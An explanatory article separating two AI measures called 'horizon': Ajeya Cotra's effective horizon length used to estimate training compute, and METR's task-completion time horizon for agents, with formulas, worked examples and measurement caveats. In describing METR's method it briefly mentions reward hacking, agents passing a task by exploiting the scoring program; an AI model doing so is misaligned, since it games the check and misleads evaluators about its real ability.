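# Training-feedback horizon and task-completion time horizon: two measures of AI that are often confused

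## Two measures that share the word "horizon"

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) use "horizon" for two different quantities, both measured in units of time. "Training needs a horizon of one hour" means that an AI model must go through an hour of experience during training before there is enough evidence to tell whether a small change has made it better. "This agent has a horizon of one hour" means that the finished system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Either claim can be true while the other is false, though people disagree about whether one quantity tends to influence the other in practice.

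The *effective horizon length* (H) applies to training. It is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. Ajeya Cotra used it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate what an extremely capable AI would cost to train. The *task-completion time horizon* applies to finished systems. It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, at which an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of success (T50) or an 80% chance (T80). METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a post of 19 March 2025.

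### Training, feedback and subjective time

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. In training, a program runs the model on some data, measures the result's error against a target or gives it a score, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the result. The program repeats these steps a great many times. The error or score is the training feedback, and how often it arrives depends heavily on the kind of training.

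Language models are first trained to predict the next token in existing documents. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The training program checks each prediction against the actual next token, so the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, and training adjusts it based on a reward, which is a number for how well it did. The reward may not come until the end of an episode, which is one complete attempt, such as a game of StarCraft or one try at a programming problem.

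Clock time is a poor measure of this experience because the same model can run faster on some machines than on others. Cotra therefore counts in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of processing a model would do in one second if it ran at human speed. She bases human speed on how fast people talk, about 2.5 words a second, and read, about four. By this measure, the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 come to roughly 3,000 subjective years of reading. AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, played the game for 400,000 subjective years, and both systems trained in far less clock time than these figures. Cotra imagines a future model that spends a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours of clock time.

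H is a length of this subjective time. For example, Cotra considers training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. A person needs several hours of play to get good at a new game, so Cotra assumes that training needs a horizon of about one hour, meaning roughly that it takes that much subjective time to tell whether a slightly altered model learns faster.

The hours in T50 are human working time, not the time an AI agent spends running. An agent is a model plus software that lets it run commands, see the results, and continue for many steps. METR gives agents tasks and compares their success rates with how long the same tasks take skilled humans. METR researcher David Rein said in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the task lengths, which range from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, are the times people need. Thomas Kwa began a list of common misreadings,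 published by METR (2026), with the idea that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. He noted that when AIs do solve a task, they usually finish much faster than a human would. An agent with a one-hour horizon may therefore finish an hour-long task in a few minutes.

### Why a forecaster would want a training horizon

The "TAI" in Cotra's title stands for transformative AI, which she defines as AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. If such a model had been trained in 2020, the world economy would have doubled by about 2024. Others define the term differently. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a lay summary of the report on the blog Cold Takes, means AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

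Cotra estimated a date by compute anchoring, which means estimating the computation needed to train such an AI and then working out when that much becomes affordable. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a look back at the report. Epoch AI, a research institute that wrote a guide to Cotra's framework, describes it as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. If the main obstacle is instead some missing idea, the method is of little use for predicting dates.

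The approach is older than the report. According to the short history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all based their forecasts on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra shifted attention from the computation needed to run a brain-sized system to the computation needed to train one, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

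That shift makes H matter. Estimating how fast a brain computes doesn't require H, but the computation needed for training depends on how much experience it takes to get each useful signal. If everything else stays the same, that computation is proportional to H, so a thousandfold longer horizon means a thousandfold more computation. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

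It also means that a long H is undesirable, because it makes the training run more expensive, whereas a long T50 is an achievement of the agent.

### How the name travelled

Researchers in reinforcement learning had used "horizon" long before Cotra did, to mean how far ahead the consequences of an action count. Her use is related, because H can be long when an action's effects take a long time to play out. She often shortened "effective horizon length" to "horizon length". She released the report as a draft and warned that its numbers were still in flux.

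Cotra does use human task time in the report, as a clue to H. The hour in the video-game example comes from how long people take to learn a game. In a footnote, she also observes that most of the language tasks GPT-3 could do would take a person less than a minute, which she calls consistent with GPT-3 having a fairly short effective horizon length on such tasks. In 2020, then, human task time was a rule of thumb for guessing at a training quantity, and nobody was yet proposing to score AI systems by it.

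In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, because Ngo thought it was becoming unhelpful to treat its arrival as a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A 1-second AGI has to beat them at tasks like trivia or spotting an ungrammatical sentence, a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. The scale more or less ends at one year, since longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into shorter pieces. Ngo judged that the systems of the time were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs.

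The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo deliberately doesn't specify how long the AI can run, or how many copies of it can run, reasoning that the usual bottleneck is whether it can do the task at all.

A commenter pointed out that a chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second will beat most AIs not specially trained for chess, but that second draws on years of practice. The commenter had also once spent a month or two designing a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) and by the end could answer questions about it instantly, and asked whether answering them was a one-second task or a two-month one. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is the month of research, so the framework calls for a 1-month AGI, and that quizzing an AI on one expert's private subject is not a fair test. This seems right, but it means that t has no definite value until someone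 specifies what the human already knows at the start. METR later had to specify this when it chose whom to time.

The same commenter doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing a piece of original research might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to be able to write the summary far sooner. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, and claimed only that the gaps between them would be shorter than one would expect without the framework.

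Ngo's post mentions Cotra's report only once. Ngo gives several reasons to expect AI to master short tasks before long ones. One is that long tasks take a model further from anything it saw in training. Another is that training on long tasks takes much more computation, "as modelled in Ajeya Cotra's timelines report". On this view, slow, compute-intensive training feedback helps explain why t rises gradually. This is a hypothesis about how the two quantities are related, and both definitions would still hold if it were false.

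METR turned Ngo's scale into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues describe an AI by the time humans need for tasks, as Ngo does, but their criteria are looser. An agent only has to reach a fixed success rate rather than beat most experts, and the tasks come from software and research work rather than from cognitive work in general. They chose one month as a milestone partly because of what Ngo wrote about 1-month AGI, but they caution that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks would not necessarily be a 1-month AGI.

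### Two accounts of descent

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI capabilities, and say that Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a 2020 report on the computing power of the brain, had discussed "similar concepts". An appendix uses the correct name for Cotra's concept, "effective horizon length", but in the body of the paper they refer to the "horizon length" of the models they tested, meaning their own metric.

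In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post about METR's trend, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons in the literature that it knows of. The group quotes her definition in full and uses it to explain why AIs do badly on long tasks, which is that most of their training consists of short exercises that are easy to grade. In a footnote, it adds that Cotra's definition is "somewhat different from ours" and that its own usage comes more directly from Ngo. A reader who skips the footnote is likely to think that METR measured what Cotra defined.

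Alexander includes no such footnote. He credits Cotra's report with introducing "concepts like 'time horizons'", which have since come into common use. He then checks her assumptions about training against METR's results as if both were on the same scale.

The texts support the footnote's account that the quantity METR measures came from Ngo. Both METR's metric and Ngo's t depend on how long a task takes a human, whereas Cotra's definition involves no human worker and would make sense even for a learning problem that no person had ever attempted. Cotra deserves credit for making "horizon" a standard word in AI forecasting. She may also have influenced Ngo, who knew her report and had worked out the t-AGI framework about two years before publishing it.

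Either name can now refer to either measure. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, uses "horizon length" in Cotra's sense, for the length of the feedback loops involved in learning something, which is under a second for balancing a pole on one's hand and months or years for running a company. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a sceptical essay from 2025, uses the term for METR's metric and credits METR with introducing "horizon length" as a benchmark earlier that year, although the term was Cotra's. Alexander does the reverse, crediting Cotra with METR's term. A later comment under Ngo's post also refers to METR's figures when it reports that "horizon lengths have indeed been increasing".

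## How feedback time enters an estimate of training compute

H is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model, which Cotra calls a perturbation, has made the model better or worse. H can vary enormously from one training problem to another. Cotra lists several things that can make it large, and the AI Futures Project quotes that passage in full.

H can be long for several reasons. Some problems rarely provide a true measure of success, and the substitutes available in the meantime are noisy or biased. In others, an action takes a long time to have its full effect. Luck can also hide the difference between a better model and a worse one, just as it takes many hands of poker to tell two good players apart. And some inputs are very rare but very important. For example, a change that makes a self-driving car slightly worse at avoiding children might not show up in thousands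 of miles of ordinary driving. Cotra expects H to usually be longer for reinforcement learning than for next-token prediction, though it varies a lot for both.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Ajeya Cotra told Daniel Filan that the question is what counts as one data point. For a language model, it may be a single word. For a model that plays StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute game, with the result at the end. It may also be an hour spent on a hard maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book, or an animal's whole life, after which it has either reproduced or not.

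Filan wondered whether H was the same as noise in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but different. Suppose a model learns to label photographs but gets feedback on only one guess in ten. It needs more photographs, but it can process them all in parallel, because no guess depends on the one before. A model learning to make a pot of coffee gets a perfectly clear signal, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, put the pot on, waited and poured, and those steps have to happen in order. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that they would be as short. She said that Atari-playing systems in 2015 looked about 7 seconds ahead, and that by 2020 systems for the multiplayer strategy games StarCraft and Dota 2 looked ahead 5 to 10 minutes.

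This is slightly at odds with the written definition, which counts noise and delay alike. The distinction matters little for total computation, since ten noisy one-second trials and a single ten-second trial both take ten subjective seconds of processing. But noise can add less calendar time than delay, because many machines can run the ten short trials at once.

H is in subjective seconds per sample, where a sample is a stretch of data long enough to give one usable signal. The unit is time, rather than a number of examples or bits, because different models take in different kinds of data, such as tokens or video frames, and a forecaster needs a common scale for them. At the rate Cotra uses for GPT-3's reading, a subjective second is about three tokens.

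The conversion depends on a judgement about what "human speed" means for a given model. Cotra notes that researchers can often choose how many times per second a model runs, so a model has no built-in pace. Reading speed is a reasonable guide for a language model, but the subjective second would be harder to define for a model whose work has no natural human pace.

### The formula

Cotra estimates the cost of training with one multiplication:

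**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- F is the computation the model does in each subjective second. Her central value is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per sample.
- P is the number of parameters. Her central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.
- K and α are constants that turn the size of the model into a number of samples, K × P^α. She takes K to be about 1,700 and α about 0.8, based on how the data needs of existing models grow with their size.

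So F × H is the computation per sample, K × P^α is the number of samples, and the subjective seconds cancel.

P is calculated from F. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra expects that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough to match human speaking speed or reaction time. Together these give a range of 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so 10¹⁶ FLOP per second corresponds to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

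With these values, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or roughly two per parameter. Because α is less than 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs only about six times as many samples. Training compute is directly proportional to H, so making H ten times as long multiplies the compute by ten.

Cotra divides the plausible values of H into three ranges, and within each she treats every tenfold step as equally likely:

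| Range | H, in subjective time | Middle value | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

(She prints 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range. That looks like a slip, since she also gives it a middle value of one year and the same thousandfold width as the others, and both of those require it to start at 1.7 weeks.)

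Multiplying her central values for an H of 32 seconds gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, twenty times the median in the table. The two figures don't have to match, because her medians are round figures from probability distributions that allow a range of values for every term.

Factors other than H can also change the total this much. Cotra considers a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million, and a very long H, averaging around five years. Her median estimate of its training compute is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is less than for the medium range above, because a model with so few parameters needs far fewer samples. She doubts that researchers could design such a model. In the interview with Filan, she ranked the computing power of the brain as the most important number in the report, because all her estimates depend on it in some way, and H as the second most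 important. Taken together, her estimates of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### A worked example

Her video-game example, with H at one subjective hour (3,600 seconds), shows the formula at a more ordinary scale. For the size of the model she looks to animals. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviours, and a mouse's brain has about 10¹² synapses. Cotra guesses that the model should be bigger than the equivalent of a bee's brain and smaller than the equivalent of a mouse's, and picks 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The working is then:

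- Number of samples: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- FLOP per sample: 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴
- Total: about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cotra gives the total as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the cost as $200 million, at an optimistic 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That total is correct for 3 billion parameters, but her printed expression has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be. As printed, the expression comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly $4 billion.

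She thought nobody had built such a model by 2020 because of the price, since learning video games quickly isn't worth $200 million. This explanation depends heavily on H. The formula would put the price at about $65,000 if the same model needed only one subjective second per sample, and at about $2 trillion if it needed a subjective year.

### Why H is not the length of an episode

It would be natural to assume that if a game lasts an hour, then H is an hour. Cotra gives an artificial example in which this goes badly wrong. An agent has a complicated body and first has to learn how to move it at all. Once it can move, it gets a reward for going left for 10,000 steps in a row, and for nothing else. Working out that left is the right direction takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but the lesson is very simple ("keep going left"). Learning to control the body is much harder, but each movement gives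 feedback almost at once. If the agent needs N samples to learn to move and M samples to learn the direction, H is something like the average:

**(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)**

Suppose that 1,000 of every million samples are for learning the direction. H is then about 11 steps, even though an episode lasts at least 10,000. But H is an average, so it depends heavily on the share of long samples. If they make up a tenth of the total, H rises to about 1,000 steps.

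Nobody knows what proportion of training samples a real task would devote to each skill. Cotra considers a case in which a fixed share of the samples goes to the quickest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on, up to a horizon of about 32 years. H is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began her research expecting the slow skills to dominate the average and ended it very unsure. She also wasn't certain that it makes sense to divide a model's abilities into separate skills with separate budgets, which is a fair worry because the same parameters can serve many purposes.

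Cotra's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. She writes that a typical game takes about 20 minutes and that the system played well with a horizon of only about two minutes. She attributes its success to fast combat tactics good enough to make up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

Both numbers look too low. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say a game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 actions. They measured the horizon through discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The discount horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards still carry much weight. They trained an agent with a discount horizon of three minutes, then continued its training with longer ones. The agent won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains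 shrank. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount setting that works out to a horizon of about 14 minutes by the same formula.

Even 14 minutes is well short of a whole game, so Cotra's point still holds. But her explanation may be too strong, because the agent improved with a longer horizon, which it would not have done if only fast tactics mattered.

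A discount horizon is a setting that researchers choose to limit how far ahead training looks for the effects of an action. It also differs from H, which depends in addition on how clear the signals are within that span. Berner and colleagues gave the agent extra rewards during the game for things like collecting resources, and found that these mattered for successful training. With such rewards, the value of a change to the model could become clear well before the game ended. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, training in the same system traced causes back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, for each adjustment. One training run therefore had time spans of 45 minutes, several minutes and two seconds, and a forecaster couldn't take H directly from any of them.

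### The argument from evolution

Cotra took values of months or years for H seriously, even though H can be much shorter than the task. Her argument starts from the premise that transformative AI, to speed up the whole economy within a few years, would need to learn new jobs or fields of science about as efficiently as a person does. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), applies the same simple rule for adjusting parameters to every piece of data and is far less efficient. OpenAI Five needed 7,000 subjective years of training, whereas professional Dota players train for a few years. SGD had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that researchers would soon write a learning rule as good as a human's.

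The alternative is *meta-learning*, in which SGD slowly trains a model that itself learns quickly. Training then requires measuring how well each version of the model learns, which takes longer than scoring a single answer.

Evolution is the one process known to have produced very good learners. Cotra thinks it shaped brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations, and that the average generation probably lasted several months or years. Slightly better learners showed their advantage by surviving and reproducing, so evolution took roughly one generation to get each feedback signal. If training a transformative model is a similar problem, its H might be similar too. Such training could put many copies of an agent in a rich simulated world, where they compete and cooperate in episodes lasting several subjective years.

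Cotra takes only the length of a generation from evolution here, and doesn't assume that training would have to repeat all of evolution's computation. She estimates that computation separately, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and gives that estimate much less weight.

Cotra calls the result a naive default, and that level of confidence seems right. The weak step is inferring H from generation length. Natural selection could act only on whether an animal reproduced, but people who train models can add rewards for partial progress, and Cotra gives several reasons why methods like this might reduce H to minutes. The argument shows why a transformative model could have a very long H, but it provides little evidence about how likely that is.

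### Does a longer horizon multiply the cost?

The formula assumes that doubling H doubles the training compute. Hilton, Tang and Schulman at OpenAI tested part of that assumption in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), with Cotra's framework in mind.

Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At every step the model saw a random digit, named it, and got a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Feedback was immediate, and no answer affected the next digit. The researchers nevertheless set the learning algorithm to credit each answer with rewards from later steps as well, over a stretch of h steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. (They did this by setting the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay, to 1 − 2/(h + 1).) At h = 1 the algorithm credits an answer only with its own reward.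 At h = 256 it also credits the answer with the rewards for hundreds of unrelated digits. Increasing h leaves the task unchanged but makes it harder to determine which answer earned which reward.

Hilton and colleagues first worked out what should happen. The noise in each adjustment has one part that comes from the task itself and another that comes from misplaced credit, which grows roughly in line with h. Twice as much noise calls for twice as many samples to average it out. The number of samples should therefore be

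**a + b × h**

where a and b depend on the model and on how well it has to perform. They then counted how many steps models of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training digits. The results closely followed a straight line of this kind. The fit was worse for large models and short horizons, and at the very shortest horizons the number of steps even fell as h rose, which they put down to imperfect training settings.

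The constant a matters most when the horizon is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 10 million steps and b is 100,000. Going from h = 1 to h = 10 raises the training required by only 9%, because the task itself accounts for nearly all of it. Going from h = 1,000 to h = 10,000 raises it about ninefold. The training required becomes proportional to the horizon only once the horizon is long enough for the second term to be much larger than the first, and Hilton and colleagues said it was unclear whether that happens for realistic tasks. They described the result as validating and refining Cotra's analysis. If anything, the refinement means that long horizons require less compute than her formula implies.

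There are reasons to suspect the opposite, though. The digits experiment had no rare rewards, and the model didn't have to explore to find out what worked. Hilton and colleagues isolated one cause of a long H, the difficulty of assigning credit over many steps, and left the others for later work. They did find that a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 than on the digits with h = 1 before its size was an efficient use of computation. A longer horizon is a plausible explanation, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

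*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is more pessimistic about using H in practice. It accepts that the proportional rule may hold when a model trains directly on a task from scratch, but few people would train a model for a long task that way. Developers can instead start with easier versions of the task (a *curriculum*), or train the model on something else first and carry over what it learned (*transfer*). Most of the training then has short feedback times, so a forecaster who uses the H of the final task will overestimate the compute needed.

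The horizon is also hard to measure. A forecaster could run experiments and fit a curve, but that takes a lot of careful work, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that even world-class teams had probably got related measurements wrong. The forecaster could instead reason about how long the feedback takes. That is likely to give too high a figure, because the obvious feedback on running a company is slow, but someone learning to do it probably learns a lot from much quicker signals. The paper suggests dividing training into phases, giving each its own horizon, and adding up the compute. That seems more sensible than using a single horizon, but the author hadn't tested it.

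### Later evidence

Both pieces are now some years old, and Hilton and colleagues trained all of their models from scratch. Most later experiments start from language models already trained on a lot of text. These experiments are less direct evidence about the assumption, but they cover some of what the digits experiment left out.

Exploration can also affect how much compute training needs. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes an artificial task in which only one exact sequence of actions succeeds, and a single mistake ruins the attempt without any sign of where it happened. An agent that guesses at random needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With four possible actions and ten steps, it needs about a million attempts on average. If it gets a signal halfway, it can solve each half separately, in about 1,000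 attempts per half. Cotra's proportional rule would be a huge underestimate under these conditions. They are extreme, since a model that already knows something about the task doesn't guess at random, but they show how much intermediate signals can reduce the number of attempts.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found a milder effect in agents that carry out tasks on websites. Agents allowed up to 20 steps from the start of training learned slowly at first, because it was hard to tell which steps had led to success. They later overtook agents with a shorter limit on complex sites that required exploration, while on simpler sites the limit made little difference. With a very short limit, fewer attempts succeeded, so agents had less to learn from. The paper proposes raising the limit as training goes on to address these problems. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) also adapts the limit to the agent's competence,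 and cites Hilton and colleagues in support.

There is also some evidence that short examples can substitute for long ones. In one experiment in *h1* (2025), a small language model learned to multiply whole numbers. Training mostly on short problems gave about the same accuracy as training on an even mix of lengths, provided that the model trained for longer. This saves money if long examples are expensive to produce, but it doesn't save computation. The result may not extend to other tasks, because in multiplication the same procedure works for numbers of any length.

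*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training run that gives a sense of how much compute slow feedback requires when a model has already had some training. The agent worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and its only reward depended on the final outcome. An average attempt took 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens, which is close to one subjective hour at the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, and about the same as her H for video games. Her formula called for 65 billion samples for the video game example, but this run used 259,200 attempts and took 42 hours on 64 processors.

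The comparison is loose, because the tasks are different and nobody would expect 90 training tasks to produce a general ability to learn. It also excludes the compute used to train the starting language model, which received feedback at every token. But it illustrates the objection in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that multiplying all of a model's training compute by the horizon of its slowest phase would give far too large a figure.

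Forecasting how much computation reinforcement learning will need is difficult even without the question of horizons. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write that the field still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. They found rules that worked well in two game environments and used them to predict the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computation. By comparison, even the median for Cotra's short range, 10³¹ FLOP, is more than ten million times the computation used to train GPT-3.

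## How the length of tasks that agents complete is measured

To measure T50, METR needs only the time humans take to complete tasks and agents' success rates on the same tasks. It doesn't need to know how a developer trained the model or how much computation the training took. However, each step in collecting and combining the times and success rates involves choices that affect the result.

### From a set of tasks to one number

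Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks make up SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) and take people between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that models from before 2023 could be measured too.

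The shortest tasks are single decisions, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Every task has an automatic scoring program.

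To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The original study used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

METR counts only the successful attempts at a task and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

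People often failed at the longer tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about half, succeeded. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that took two hours for the people who completed it. METR had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the times.

Next, each agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, while METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now specifies six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

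METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln T50 − ln t)))**

- t is the human time for the task.
- T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals T50, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The fitting procedure finds the values of T50 and β that best match the runs. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of one task then together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

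GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates for it: a T50 of 2 hours 17 minutes and a T80 of 25 minutes. These two points are enough to work out β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β × ln(137/25) = ln 4, and β is about 0.81. The formula then gives GPT-5's predicted success at any other length:

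| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes (T80) | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes (T50) | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect as going from four hours to eight. This is an assumption of the method, and it is wrong for some lengths.

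To get a margin of error, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample from their task families, tasks and runs. The interval mostly reflects how much T50 might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same general kind.

### What a two-hour horizon means

T50 measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR says agents work faster than people largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go, and they need to look up fewer things.

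An agent with a two-hour horizon can also fail at much shorter tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 26 AIs and found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If success depended only on how long a task takes people, and the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI. Trying an agent on a particular one-hour job a few times is a better way to find out whether it can do that job than looking up its T50.

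Agents achieve higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that T80 was four to six times shorter than T50. Taken literally, the GPT-5 curve above reaches 99% only for tasks of about 30 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A task's measured length also depends on who does it. Ngo's t-AGI scale didn't specify what the human already knows at the start. METR uses the time taken by someone who knows the field but is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than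 the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. An agent with an eight-hour T50 is therefore far from being able to do an experienced employee's daily work.

T50 also depends on the field. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to mathematical programming problems and recommends reading the resulting T50 and T80 as summaries of that benchmark, since they depend on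 the human baseline and the kind of task.

In some fields the method may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and AI success on them. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. When an agent does about as well on long tasks as on short ones, its success curve is nearly flat, so a small change in its success rate can shift the 50% point by a very large amount.

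There may also be a large gap between tests and everyday work within a single field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are estimates converted from an index that combines many other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap in this direction is plausible, because Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and most real work is messier than a test.

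### Why 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

METR counts a piece of work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI, could each take one problem. An agent with a T50 of one hour would solve about 500 of them, but that result would provide no evidence about how the agent would do on anything longer than an hour.

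METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system. Each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The steps have to happen in order, as in Cotra's example of making coffee.

The definition gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) wonders whether the concept starts to break down at several weeks of work. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a team can divide a month-long software project by writing a design document and working on the parts separately. She suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a school test with 100 questions is 100 short tasks.

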